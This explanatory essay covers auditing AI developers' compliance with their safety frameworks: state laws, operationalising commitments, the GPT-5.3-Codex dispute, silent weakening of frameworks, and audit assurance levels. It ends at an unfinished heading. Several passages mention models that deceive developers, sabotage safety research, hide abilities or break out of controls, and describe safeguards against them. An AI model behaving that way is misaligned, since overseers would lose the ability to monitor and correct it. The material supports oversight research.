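# Auditing AI developers' compliance with safety commitments, and the human factors that distort audits

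## What a compliance audit of an AI developer is

A compliance audit of an AI developer is an outside check of whether the company keeps its commitments about the safety of its models. The developers concerned build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among the best known, have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for (such as helping to make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack) and what it will do if it finds them. The public cannot see the work that these policies cover. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check on them, and that September six American companies promised looser outside checks.

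The auditor's question can be as simple as whether a company ran a test when it said it would. Suppose a company has promised to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. It releases a model on a Monday. The auditor asks for the records and receives a test report dated the previous Friday. The company deletes its computer logs on a schedule, and the surviving log begins on the day of release. It shows a third of the test questions running on the Friday after release. The head of the safety team says in a letter that these late runs only repeated earlier ones.

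The promise in this story is a *commitment*, a statement in a framework, an agreement or a law that binds the developer to a practice. The letter is a *representation*, a formal assertion by company staff that the auditor may weigh as evidence but need not believe. "A third of the questions ran four days after release" is a *finding*, a statement of what the evidence shows. The *verdict* is the auditor's conclusion that the commitment was kept, that it was broken, or that this cannot be determined. The finding does not settle the verdict here, because the company kept its commitment if the letter is true but broke it if the late runs were the first runs.

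An auditor can make two kinds of error: a *wrong pass*, which is a verdict of compliance when the company breached its commitment, and a *wrong fail*, which is a verdict of breach when the company kept it. (The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here, because some writers count a clean result as the positive one and others count a detected breach.) *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists both errors among the dangers of outside checks, because a wrong fail can damage the company's reputation and a wrong pass can give everybody else a false sense of security. An auditor could avoid both errors by always answering "cannot be determined", but such audits would be useless.

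### Testing, adequacy, compliance and incidents

People use "audit" for at least four kinds of work, and a clean result in one is no evidence of a clean result in the others.

The most familiar kind is model testing, in which an outside expert examines what the model can do or whether its safeguards hold. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes between outsiders who check the developer's own testing, those who apply their own methods, and those who provide expertise or staff the developer lacks. The report expressly excludes auditing practice and regulatory compliance. This division is sensible because a tester studies the model, while a compliance auditor studies the company. The auditor can still use test results as evidence. If an outsider repeats the pathogen test and gets a very different score from the one the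 company reported, the auditor has reason to doubt the company's report.

A compliance audit checks whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and takes those commitments as they stand. An *adequacy review* checks whether the commitments would reduce the risk enough if the company kept them all. The reviewer must judge how dangerous the models are, how good the tests are and how much risk is tolerable, and experts differ on all of this. Homewood and colleagues separate the two and deal only with compliance. They also tend to reserve "audit" for checks that the law requires and use "review" for those a company undergoes voluntarily, which are usually less formal. In their account, both are needed because of an information asymmetry: the people who carry out a framework know whether they follow it, and almost nobody else does. The company's own board and senior managers often don't know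 either.

In an incident investigation, the investigator starts with an event, such as a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, and works backwards to the causes. A company may have an incident even though it kept every commitment, because nobody foresaw the failure. Only an audit would reveal that a company had broken several commitments for a year without an incident.

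Some proposals combine these activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. These standards include the company's own policies, regulation and industry best practice. An auditor who measures a company against best practice is partly judging whether its practices are adequate, as well as whether it complies with its commitments. An auditor can reasonably do both, provided the report keeps the two verdicts separate.

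A company can pass a compliance audit and still be unsafe. Suppose the company with the pathogen test has perfect records this time. Its framework says that if a model answers more than 80 per cent of the test questions correctly, the company will hold it back until it has added safeguards. The new model scores 62 per cent two weeks before release, and the company releases it. But suppose also that the questions came from textbooks, and that the real danger is a model's ability to tell a novice in the lab why his culture has died. The test did not measure that ability, and the model is very good at it. The Frontier Model Forum says reviewers of test methods should look for much the same weakness, since a test of knowledge about pathogens may reflect general microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. The compliance auditor would still have to find that the company kept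 its commitment, because it promised a test and a threshold and delivered both.

A company can also break a commitment without endangering anyone, for example by finishing its tests of a harmless model four days late. A verdict on compliance is therefore only as useful as the commitments behind it, and a company that expects an audit has an incentive to make its commitments easier to keep. There are still two reasons to audit compliance separately. First, whether a test took place on a given date is a question of fact, so people who disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree on the answer. Second, even an excellent framework doesn't protect anyone if the staff ignore it.

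### Where the commitments and duties come from

An auditor needs a text to audit against. Such texts have seven main sources, and as of early December 2026 only the Illinois law requires an independent compliance audit.

| Source | Whom it binds | What the check covers | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company that publishes one | Whatever the company has promised | The company, or an outside reviewer if it has promised one | The company decides |
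| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Companies that signed; voluntary | Internal accountability and governance | The company | May 2024 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign; voluntary, but tied to duties in the EU's AI Act | Adherence to the company's own framework | The company, with the European Commission's AI Office as supervisor | August 2025, when the duties began |
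| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | State bodies; no duty to hire an auditor | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | State bodies; no duty to hire an auditor | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the company's own framework and with the duties to publish | An independent third party, every year | January 1, 2028 |
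| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies that signed; voluntary | Whether internal controls work as intended | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Signed September 29, 2026 |

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. Such a framework is voluntary on its own, and the company that wrote it can change it. The Seoul commitments, which developers signed at an international summit in 2024, made publishing a framework a shared pledge but gave no one the power to enforce it. The European code carries more weight because developers sign it to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. However, Homewood and colleagues report that its third draft recommended that companies themselves assess whether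 they will adhere to their frameworks.

The White House accord is a single page, signed by President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary and as a turn towards what the president called "self-policing". Each company is to run internal controls on its models, authorize an internal team to check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work "as intended" by the company, so each company sets the standard for its own assessment.

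The three state laws share one template. The first, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that under this approach the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would have gone further as introduced by requiring large developers to retain third-party auditors, but legislators removed that duty before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027,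 and the state's Department of Financial Services may still add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

Illinois restored the audit requirement. Its law otherwise closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two, and the audit is its most notable addition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million the year before. From January 1, 2028, such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The words "comply with" matter most to an auditor, because they make a breach of the company's own policy a breach of the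 law. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. (California and Virginia have begun to legislate on the separate question of who may act as an auditor.) The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

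The Act does not define "substantially" or "material", so the first auditors will have to decide how large a lapse counts. An auditor could argue either way, for example, about whether a test that finished four days late is a material deviation. The Act also requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, but it does not set those thresholds, so a company with lax ones can comply in full. The Illinois audit is thus a compliance audit in the strict sense, and the law leaves the framework's adequacy largely to the developer. The main restraint on a company that wants to weaken its framework is publicity, since it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

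A yearly audit may also be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers change their models and the surrounding software so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

Congress could still change the law before the first Illinois audit takes place. At the beginning of December 2026 there was no comprehensive federal law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, which could put the Illinois audit in doubt (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In November Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed instead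 that federal law should override only the weaker state laws. Her revision would also add its own audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. The Illinois Act allows a developer to comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated, but only if that standard includes independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

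Whatever text the auditor works from, most of the evidence comes from the company. Illinois entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the task, but he can only ask for documents he suspects exist. The company knows what it has kept, what it has deleted and which of its employees remember the week of the release. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels for audits, and at the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The auditor of the pathogen test was in that position, with a dated report, half a log and a letter. He saw only part of the record, much of which the company had chosen, and had to fill the gaps by judgement.

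## Turning a written commitment into something an auditor can test

An auditor must judge what would count as keeping a commitment before he looks at any evidence. Companies write their safety frameworks in ordinary prose, and often leave out who must act, by when, or how anyone could tell whether they had. Homewood and colleagues use the term *operationalisation* for turning a broad promise into points that someone can observe and score. An auditor can skip this step and grade the commitment as written. Otherwise, he can check whether each control on a list is present, or use a description of the company's processes to grade how mature they are.

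### One commitment, assessed three ways

Microsoft's framework contains a commitment short enough to illustrate all three methods. In the February 2026 version, quoted in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), Microsoft promises that "at least every twelve months" it will have "an explicit discussion on how this framework may need to be improved".

The simplest method is to grade that sentence as written. The auditor can use pass and fail, or degrees such as "partially compliant", or state how confident he is that the company complied. Outsiders can then match every grade to a sentence they have read. But suppose that two managers talked about the framework over lunch in March and nobody took notes. The text would allow one auditor to pass the company because a discussion took place, and another to fail it because a chat over lunch is hardly "explicit".

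Controls leave less room for such disagreement. A control is a policy, process or technical measure that modifies risk, and the auditor checks whether the company has each one. Writing controls for Microsoft's promise requires breaking the sentence into parts. The right-hand column below is an illustration, and Microsoft may do something quite different.

| Element | What Microsoft wrote | What a control could specify |
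|---|---|---|
| Actor | "We" | A named executive calls the meeting; the people who run the safety tests attend |
| Trigger | The passing of time | The date of the last recorded discussion |
| Deadline | "At least every twelve months" | No more than 365 days between two recorded discussions |
| Evidence | Nothing | Agenda, minutes, and interviews with two people who attended |
| Pass criterion | "An explicit discussion" | The minutes show that those present considered at least one possible change to the framework |

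An auditor can now answer yes or no to each item. Homewood and colleagues add that staff find controls easier to follow than vague prose, and that a failed control shows the company what to repair. Auditors in finance and technology already work this way. The drawbacks are the cost and a list too rigid to adapt when a new risk appears.

A company can fail a control without breaking its commitment. The managers may have held a proper discussion and lost the minutes, so a finding of breach would be wrong. An auditor can just as easily miss a real breach. Homewood and colleagues use the example of a company that wants to keep its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, accurate after release. Their mock controls include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A company could have all of these and a safety case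 that is months out of date. They also expect the company, or a firm it hires, to write the controls before the review begins. The auditor should therefore check that the controls cover the whole commitment before testing a random selection of them.

The maturity method grades a process on a five-level scale, from "reactive", where people act inconsistently and without a formal procedure, to "optimized", where independent reviewers have confirmed that the process is among the best in its field. The usual target is level three, at which the company has fully defined the process and carries it out consistently. For Microsoft's promise, level one might mean that the discussion happens when somebody remembers it. At level three, the company would have a written procedure, a regular date for the discussion, and a set way for it to lead to a decision about the framework. Homewood and colleagues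 apply the scale to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. This use is sensible because a single forecast is little evidence of whether a company forecasts well.

Maturity grades have a serious weakness for an auditor who must report individual breaches. A company that reaches the target level for a process counts as compliant with the related commitment. A company with an excellent testing procedure that ran one pathogen test four days late could therefore pass, even though it broke its promise. Maturity grades suit promises to keep doing something well, but a promise to do a particular thing by a particular date is better tested with controls. Homewood and colleagues seem to agree. The least demanding of their three model reviews uses only the commitment's text, and the other two use controls. None uses maturity grades, which they say are rare in compliance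 work.

### Wording that leaves the verdict to the auditor

No method can extract a duty that the company did not write into its commitment. Zhu ranks the verbs in safety frameworks by strength. "Must", "will" and plain statements of present practice are the strongest, followed by "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". An auditor can use the same ranking to decide what can be tested.

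Anthropic's 2025 framework contained a clause under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic could not break this clause, because it would comply whether or not it consulted anybody. An auditor who records it as "kept" adds a pass to the report without having learned anything. Listing it separately as a statement that imposes no duty would be more honest. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies replace such clauses with if-then commitments, which name the conditions that oblige the company to call in an expert.

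"Appropriate" and "necessary" cause a different problem because they impose a duty without specifying what it requires. In one of Zhu's examples, a developer replaced the names of three councils in its framework with "appropriate governance function". An auditor could have asked for the three councils' minutes, but now must decide which body would have been appropriate or accept the company's choice. In another example, a promise that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards) would lead to an updated safety case became a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". If the company deems no update necessary, the auditor can check only that opinion.

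Thresholds can lose their meaning in the same way. Google DeepMind once set one of its danger levels at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An auditor could have tried to measure a doubling, but to test the new wording they would have to choose both the size of the increase and the historical period themselves. A threshold with a number can still be lax. Until 2026, xAI accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The company has since replaced that figure, which any auditor could have checked, with general criteria for acceptable risk. These may be better or worse as a standard, but they are much harder to audit.

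When there is such a gap, the auditor can ask for the working definition that staff used and for proof of when they adopted it. The auditor can also supply a definition, ideally before seeing the evidence, but has then written part of the standard and should say so in the report. If neither option is defensible, the verdict is "cannot be determined". Homewood and colleagues accept that reviewers will sometimes have to give this verdict, and suggest that reviewers also list the commitments the company should make more precise.

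### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI announced in the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that dangerous, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

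Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group said the High rating called for special safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. The company replied that it was confident of its compliance and that the watchdog had misread the text.

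A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists a threshold for each dangerous capability, the risk that follows from crossing it, and the safeguards OpenAI requires. For the High threshold in cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The table gives two risks for this threshold. Criminals could use the model to carry out more attacks, and, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the model could break out of OpenAI's own controls, which would undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

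On the watchdog's reading, a High rating is enough by itself. The safeguards column, where a reader would look to find out what OpenAI must do, contains no condition about autonomy. The framework's list of responses to long-range autonomy also supports this reading, because it includes a safeguards report on misalignment for any model that is High in any tracked category.

OpenAI reads the safeguards as a response to the risk listed beside them. That risk arises only when a model combines hacking skill with long-range autonomy, so on that reading a model without the autonomy doesn't need the safeguards. The framework's layout gives this some support. OpenAI requires no protection against misalignment beside the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which would be odd if a High rating were enough to trigger it in every category. The passage about the safeguards report is also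 in the row for long-range autonomy, under "potential response", so OpenAI can say that it concerns only models with this autonomy.

Both readings are possible, and OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him. Anyone turning the table into controls when OpenAI published it in April 2025 would have had to ask whether the trigger was "High" or "High with long-range autonomy". OpenAI could then have answered almost ten months before a release depended on it. Instead, it explained its reading in the system card on the day of the release. An auditor should give little weight to a clarification made only when the commitment has to be met. An internal memo from 2025 with the same reading would deserve much more weight, because it would show that OpenAI had not adopted the reading to suit this model.

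Even if the auditor accepts OpenAI's reading, he still has to find out whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. The company relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, and has conceded that it has no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI describes the new model's results in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security company, tested whether it could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

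The weakest point in OpenAI's position is that it used two standards of proof. It assumed the model had a dangerous hacking capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed the model lacked the autonomy capability because proxy tests had not demonstrated it. Had it been equally cautious about both, it would probably have owed the safeguards under either reading. Since the disputed safeguards concern internal use, an auditor would also need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and what the company counts as "large-scale". An auditor with only the public record should conclude that compliance cannot be determined. One with full access could settle most of the facts, but would still have to choose a reading and defend it. California's Attorney General, who could also settle the matter, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

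In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time over a promise that is easier to test. In May OpenAI had published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. They found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the older Preparedness Framework, under which it did assess these models, the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

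The actor, the trigger and the expected result are clear in this case, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers or only assign them. Outsiders can see that the tiers are missing from the reports, while an auditor could ask for the internal assessments and learn whether anybody made them. The auditor would also have to decide which of OpenAI's two frameworks to audit. According to the Midas Project, the older one has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI could follow it fully and still break the newer one.

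### Commitments that change between audits

Microsoft now commits to a yearly discussion, but it previously committed to one every six months. A nine-month gap would have broken the old commitment but not the new one. In its list of changes, Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which shows that the interval changed but not that it doubled. An auditor who has only the current text could not tell from it that an earlier version was stricter.

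Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how common this is. He collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks, 43 texts in all, and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. For the seven developers with at least two versions, he compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions sentence by sentence and matched each old commitment to its counterpart in the new text. He recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document, and he also looked for new commitments. This produced 710 entries. He counted a change as *material* if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the wording binds the company, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a result.

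For each material change Zhu asked what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision. A change is *announced* if the reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction, and *partially announced* if the account names the commitment or its type but not the direction or substance. It is *silent* if the account does not identify it at all. From these he calculated two rates:

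Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The eight pairs for which the developer had published an account contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and another 134 were partially announced. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30 per cent. The strict rate, which also counts the partially announced ones, is 64 per cent. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision.

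| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of altered old commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
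| Microsoft, first to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Zhu counted changes that strengthened a commitment in some respects and weakened it in others as weakenings, but the share is still 70 per cent without them. Developers also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's revision, so the frameworks as a whole did not necessarily weaken by the same amount.

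Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings, at 70 per cent against 52 on the strict formula. This is the study's most suggestive result, but also its least secure. On the lenient formula the rates were almost the same, at 33 and 30 per cent. Developers were therefore about equally likely to leave out weakenings and strengthenings altogether, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. The comparison includes only 54 strengthenings, and Zhu's significance test treats the changes as independent although they come from eight revisions. He draws no conclusion about motive, and notes that the people who write these accounts may simply be keen on the new measures.

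Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first pass of the coding, and Zhu alone settled the disputed entries under a codebook he had written. No other human coded the material independently, and Zhu's later checks also relied on Claude models. Agreement in those checks was high on which changes were material but much lower on whether a developer had announced a change. On that second question, agreement with Zhu's codes on a sample fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disputes were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced". When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries from an earlier round of coding, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent and the strict rate from 67 to 64. Counting sections of a framework rather than single commitments gives a strict rate of 49 per cent and a lenient rate of 20. It seems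 safe to conclude that developers' own accounts leave out or blur a large share of the changes, but not to rely on the exact figures.

The largest revision in the study came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Under version 2.2, if a model in training proved as capable as one that needed a higher standard of security, Anthropic would pause training until it had put that standard in place and established that it was sufficient. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development when it is in the lead, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

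Anthropic announced this change and argued for it at length, so Zhu does not count it as silent. But the change alters the evidence an auditor needs. An auditor could have checked the old promise by comparing the model's test results with the date the security standard was ready, both of which were in Anthropic's records. To check the new one, the auditor must find out what Anthropic believed about its rivals' unreleased models and whether it had reason to believe it. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and its account, some 14,000 words long, does not mention this. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone. Anthropic had silently loosened a commitment before. In version 1.0, it promised to pause scaling or delay release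 whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In version 2.0, of October 2024, the nearest equivalent was a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

### The case for flexible wording and revision

Developers have good reasons not to specify everything in advance. A precise commitment can require a company to run a test that no longer measures anything. OpenAI used to report its models' results on hacking exercises at high-school, college and professional level, but now reports only the professional ones because its models have become so capable. If a framework had required the high-school exercises, a company could comply fully by running them and still learn nothing from the results. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it argued that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep pace, and that a year of practice had taught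 it which risks to prioritize. California's legislators accepted a version of this argument when they let companies design their own safeguards. Singer and colleagues warn that regulating too early may entrench methods that don't work, while regulating too late leaves people exposed.

Anthropic's argument for its rewrite concerns the duty itself, not just the method. The company maintains that it should make commitments that are difficult but achievable alone, and that some risks are manageable only if the whole industry acts. This argument has some merit, because a company that pauses while its competitors carry on may give up its influence without making anyone safer, and a promise that managers expect to abandon under pressure is worth little. However, the same reasoning would excuse almost any retreat, because a company can always point to a less careful rival.

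The case for flexibility is strongest for methods of testing and weakest for thresholds and consequences. New science may well require a better test for dangerous knowledge of pathogens, but it is hard to see what scientific advance required Google DeepMind to drop "2x". A company can stay flexible without being vague. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a developer which expects its security measures to change should name the sources it will consult, how it will choose among new measures, and who is responsible. An auditor can check all three without knowing in advance what the measures will be.

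Developers can revise a commitment without readers losing track of it. California has the same 30-day rule for material changes as Illinois, and the European code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can meet both duties with general remarks, and proposes requiring it to list every material change and its direction. A redline, which is a copy with all the edits marked, would meet most of that requirement. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, though not for version 3.0. When Zhu traced the smaller revision that followed, he found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Under the strict formula, someone who read only the two written summaries would have missed two of the five.

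Until such a duty exists, auditors have to reconstruct the history of the text themselves. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a framework but kept the same web address or version label, and in two of them the changes were material. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its separate compliance document, so outsiders can read its description of what changed but cannot check it against them. An auditor with access to the company can ask for the text in force on the date of each test and release, and should judge each one by that text.

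## What auditors are allowed to see, and what each level of access can show

Once auditors have settled what a commitment requires, they need evidence of what the company did. The access the company gives them limits what they can conclude. If they have read only its policies, they can report that it has a rule about testing, but not whether anyone follows it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence concerns how a company intends to govern itself, and procedural evidence concerns the processes it has set up to do so. Operational evidence comes from watching or questioning the people who do the work, and technical evidence comes from the models and the computers that run them. The table applies these four kinds of evidence to a promise to run a pathogen test before each release.

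| Kind | Examples | What it can show about the promise | What it cannot show | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization chart, board minutes, signed representations | Who is responsible for the test and what managers claim about it | Whether anybody ran it | Public to medium |
| Procedural | Written test procedure, internal reports, approval emails | That a procedure exists and that somebody signed off a result | Whether staff follow the procedure or habits of their own | Low to medium |
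| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, messages, a demonstration of the test from start to finish | How staff run the test in practice, including what nobody wrote down | Events that staff have forgotten or will not discuss | Low to high |
| Technical | System logs, test results, the auditor's own tests | When a test ran and what the model can do | Who decided to release the model, and why | Mostly high |

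In the original example, the letter from the head of the safety team was structural evidence, and it showed only what the company claimed. The report dated Friday was procedural, and somebody could have typed the date afterwards. The log was technical and the best evidence of timing, but it began on the day of the release. With operational access, the auditor could have asked a member of the team to run the test in front of him and noted every place where the software records a start time, since one of those records might have survived. He could also have contacted an outside biologist who had scored the answers and asked when they arrived. Homewood and colleagues rate such outside inquiries as low in confidentiality, and another advantage is that the company doesn't write the reply.

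Technical evidence isn't always the strongest. An auditor who repeats the pathogen test learns how well the model scores today, but not whether anybody ran the test before the release. If the developer promised that its board would consider the results, board minutes and interviews with directors are better evidence than any log.

Homewood and colleagues propose three model reviews, the least demanding of which uses only structural evidence. It takes little work and is safe, because the auditor reads a few documents and never touches a sensitive system, but it checks little more than the company's account of itself. The second review adds procedural evidence and staff interviews, and only the third uses all four kinds of evidence.

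### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support. At each higher level, the auditor has more time and access and takes less on trust. An auditor with *black-box* access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal workings, and *white-box* access includes all of them, including the weights.

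| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; safety documents and decision records; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | All of AAL-3, with tamper-evident logs and inspections of sites at short notice |
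| Methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; reading documents | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; comparing decisions with policy | Automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as managers make them | Checks on hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
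| Readiness, as stated in January 2026 | Possible already | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs carry "very high uncertainty." The later dates depended on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

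After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report that he found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. He would miss abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out, differences between the company's documents and its practice, systems he was never told about, and deliberate concealment. He largely accepts what the company tells him. In the pathogen case, he would read the report and the letter and would probably pass the company.

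At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence he gathered himself. He might report that he reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one model. He can catch negligence, sloppy records and a company that reports only its favourable results. With a sample of the testing logs and the release checklist, he would have a good chance of finding the late runs of the pathogen test. But he assumes his samples are representative, so he can miss problems in whatever he didn't sample. He can also miss a secret training run, a sophisticated fraud or concealment that has gone on for years.

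Auditors at these two levels can therefore catch errors, but they largely assume that the company isn't deceiving them. A company that forges its records may pass an audit that it would likely fail if it had lost them. When auditors at AAL-2 give a verdict of "kept", they should state beside it that the verdict depends on the company not having deceived them.

Detecting deception becomes a main aim of the audit at AAL-3. The auditor might report that he can continuously monitor all major training runs, and that the company's records of computer use rule out an undisclosed run above an agreed size. He could still miss a very sophisticated deception involving tampered monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

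Brundage and colleagues took the idea for AAL-4 from arms control, where each side must assume that the other may cheat. An auditor at this level might conclude from hardware checks and cryptographic records that a company has complied with limits on training a model for dangerous purposes, even allowing for attempts at evasion. The auditor would miss only evasion methods that were new to the checks' designers, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. No auditor could work at this level when they wrote.

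The scale has a weakness in practice because each level combines time, access and method. An auditor may have six weeks and free access to the building, or two years and almost no documents, and a single number would describe neither case well.

### True findings that mislead about the company

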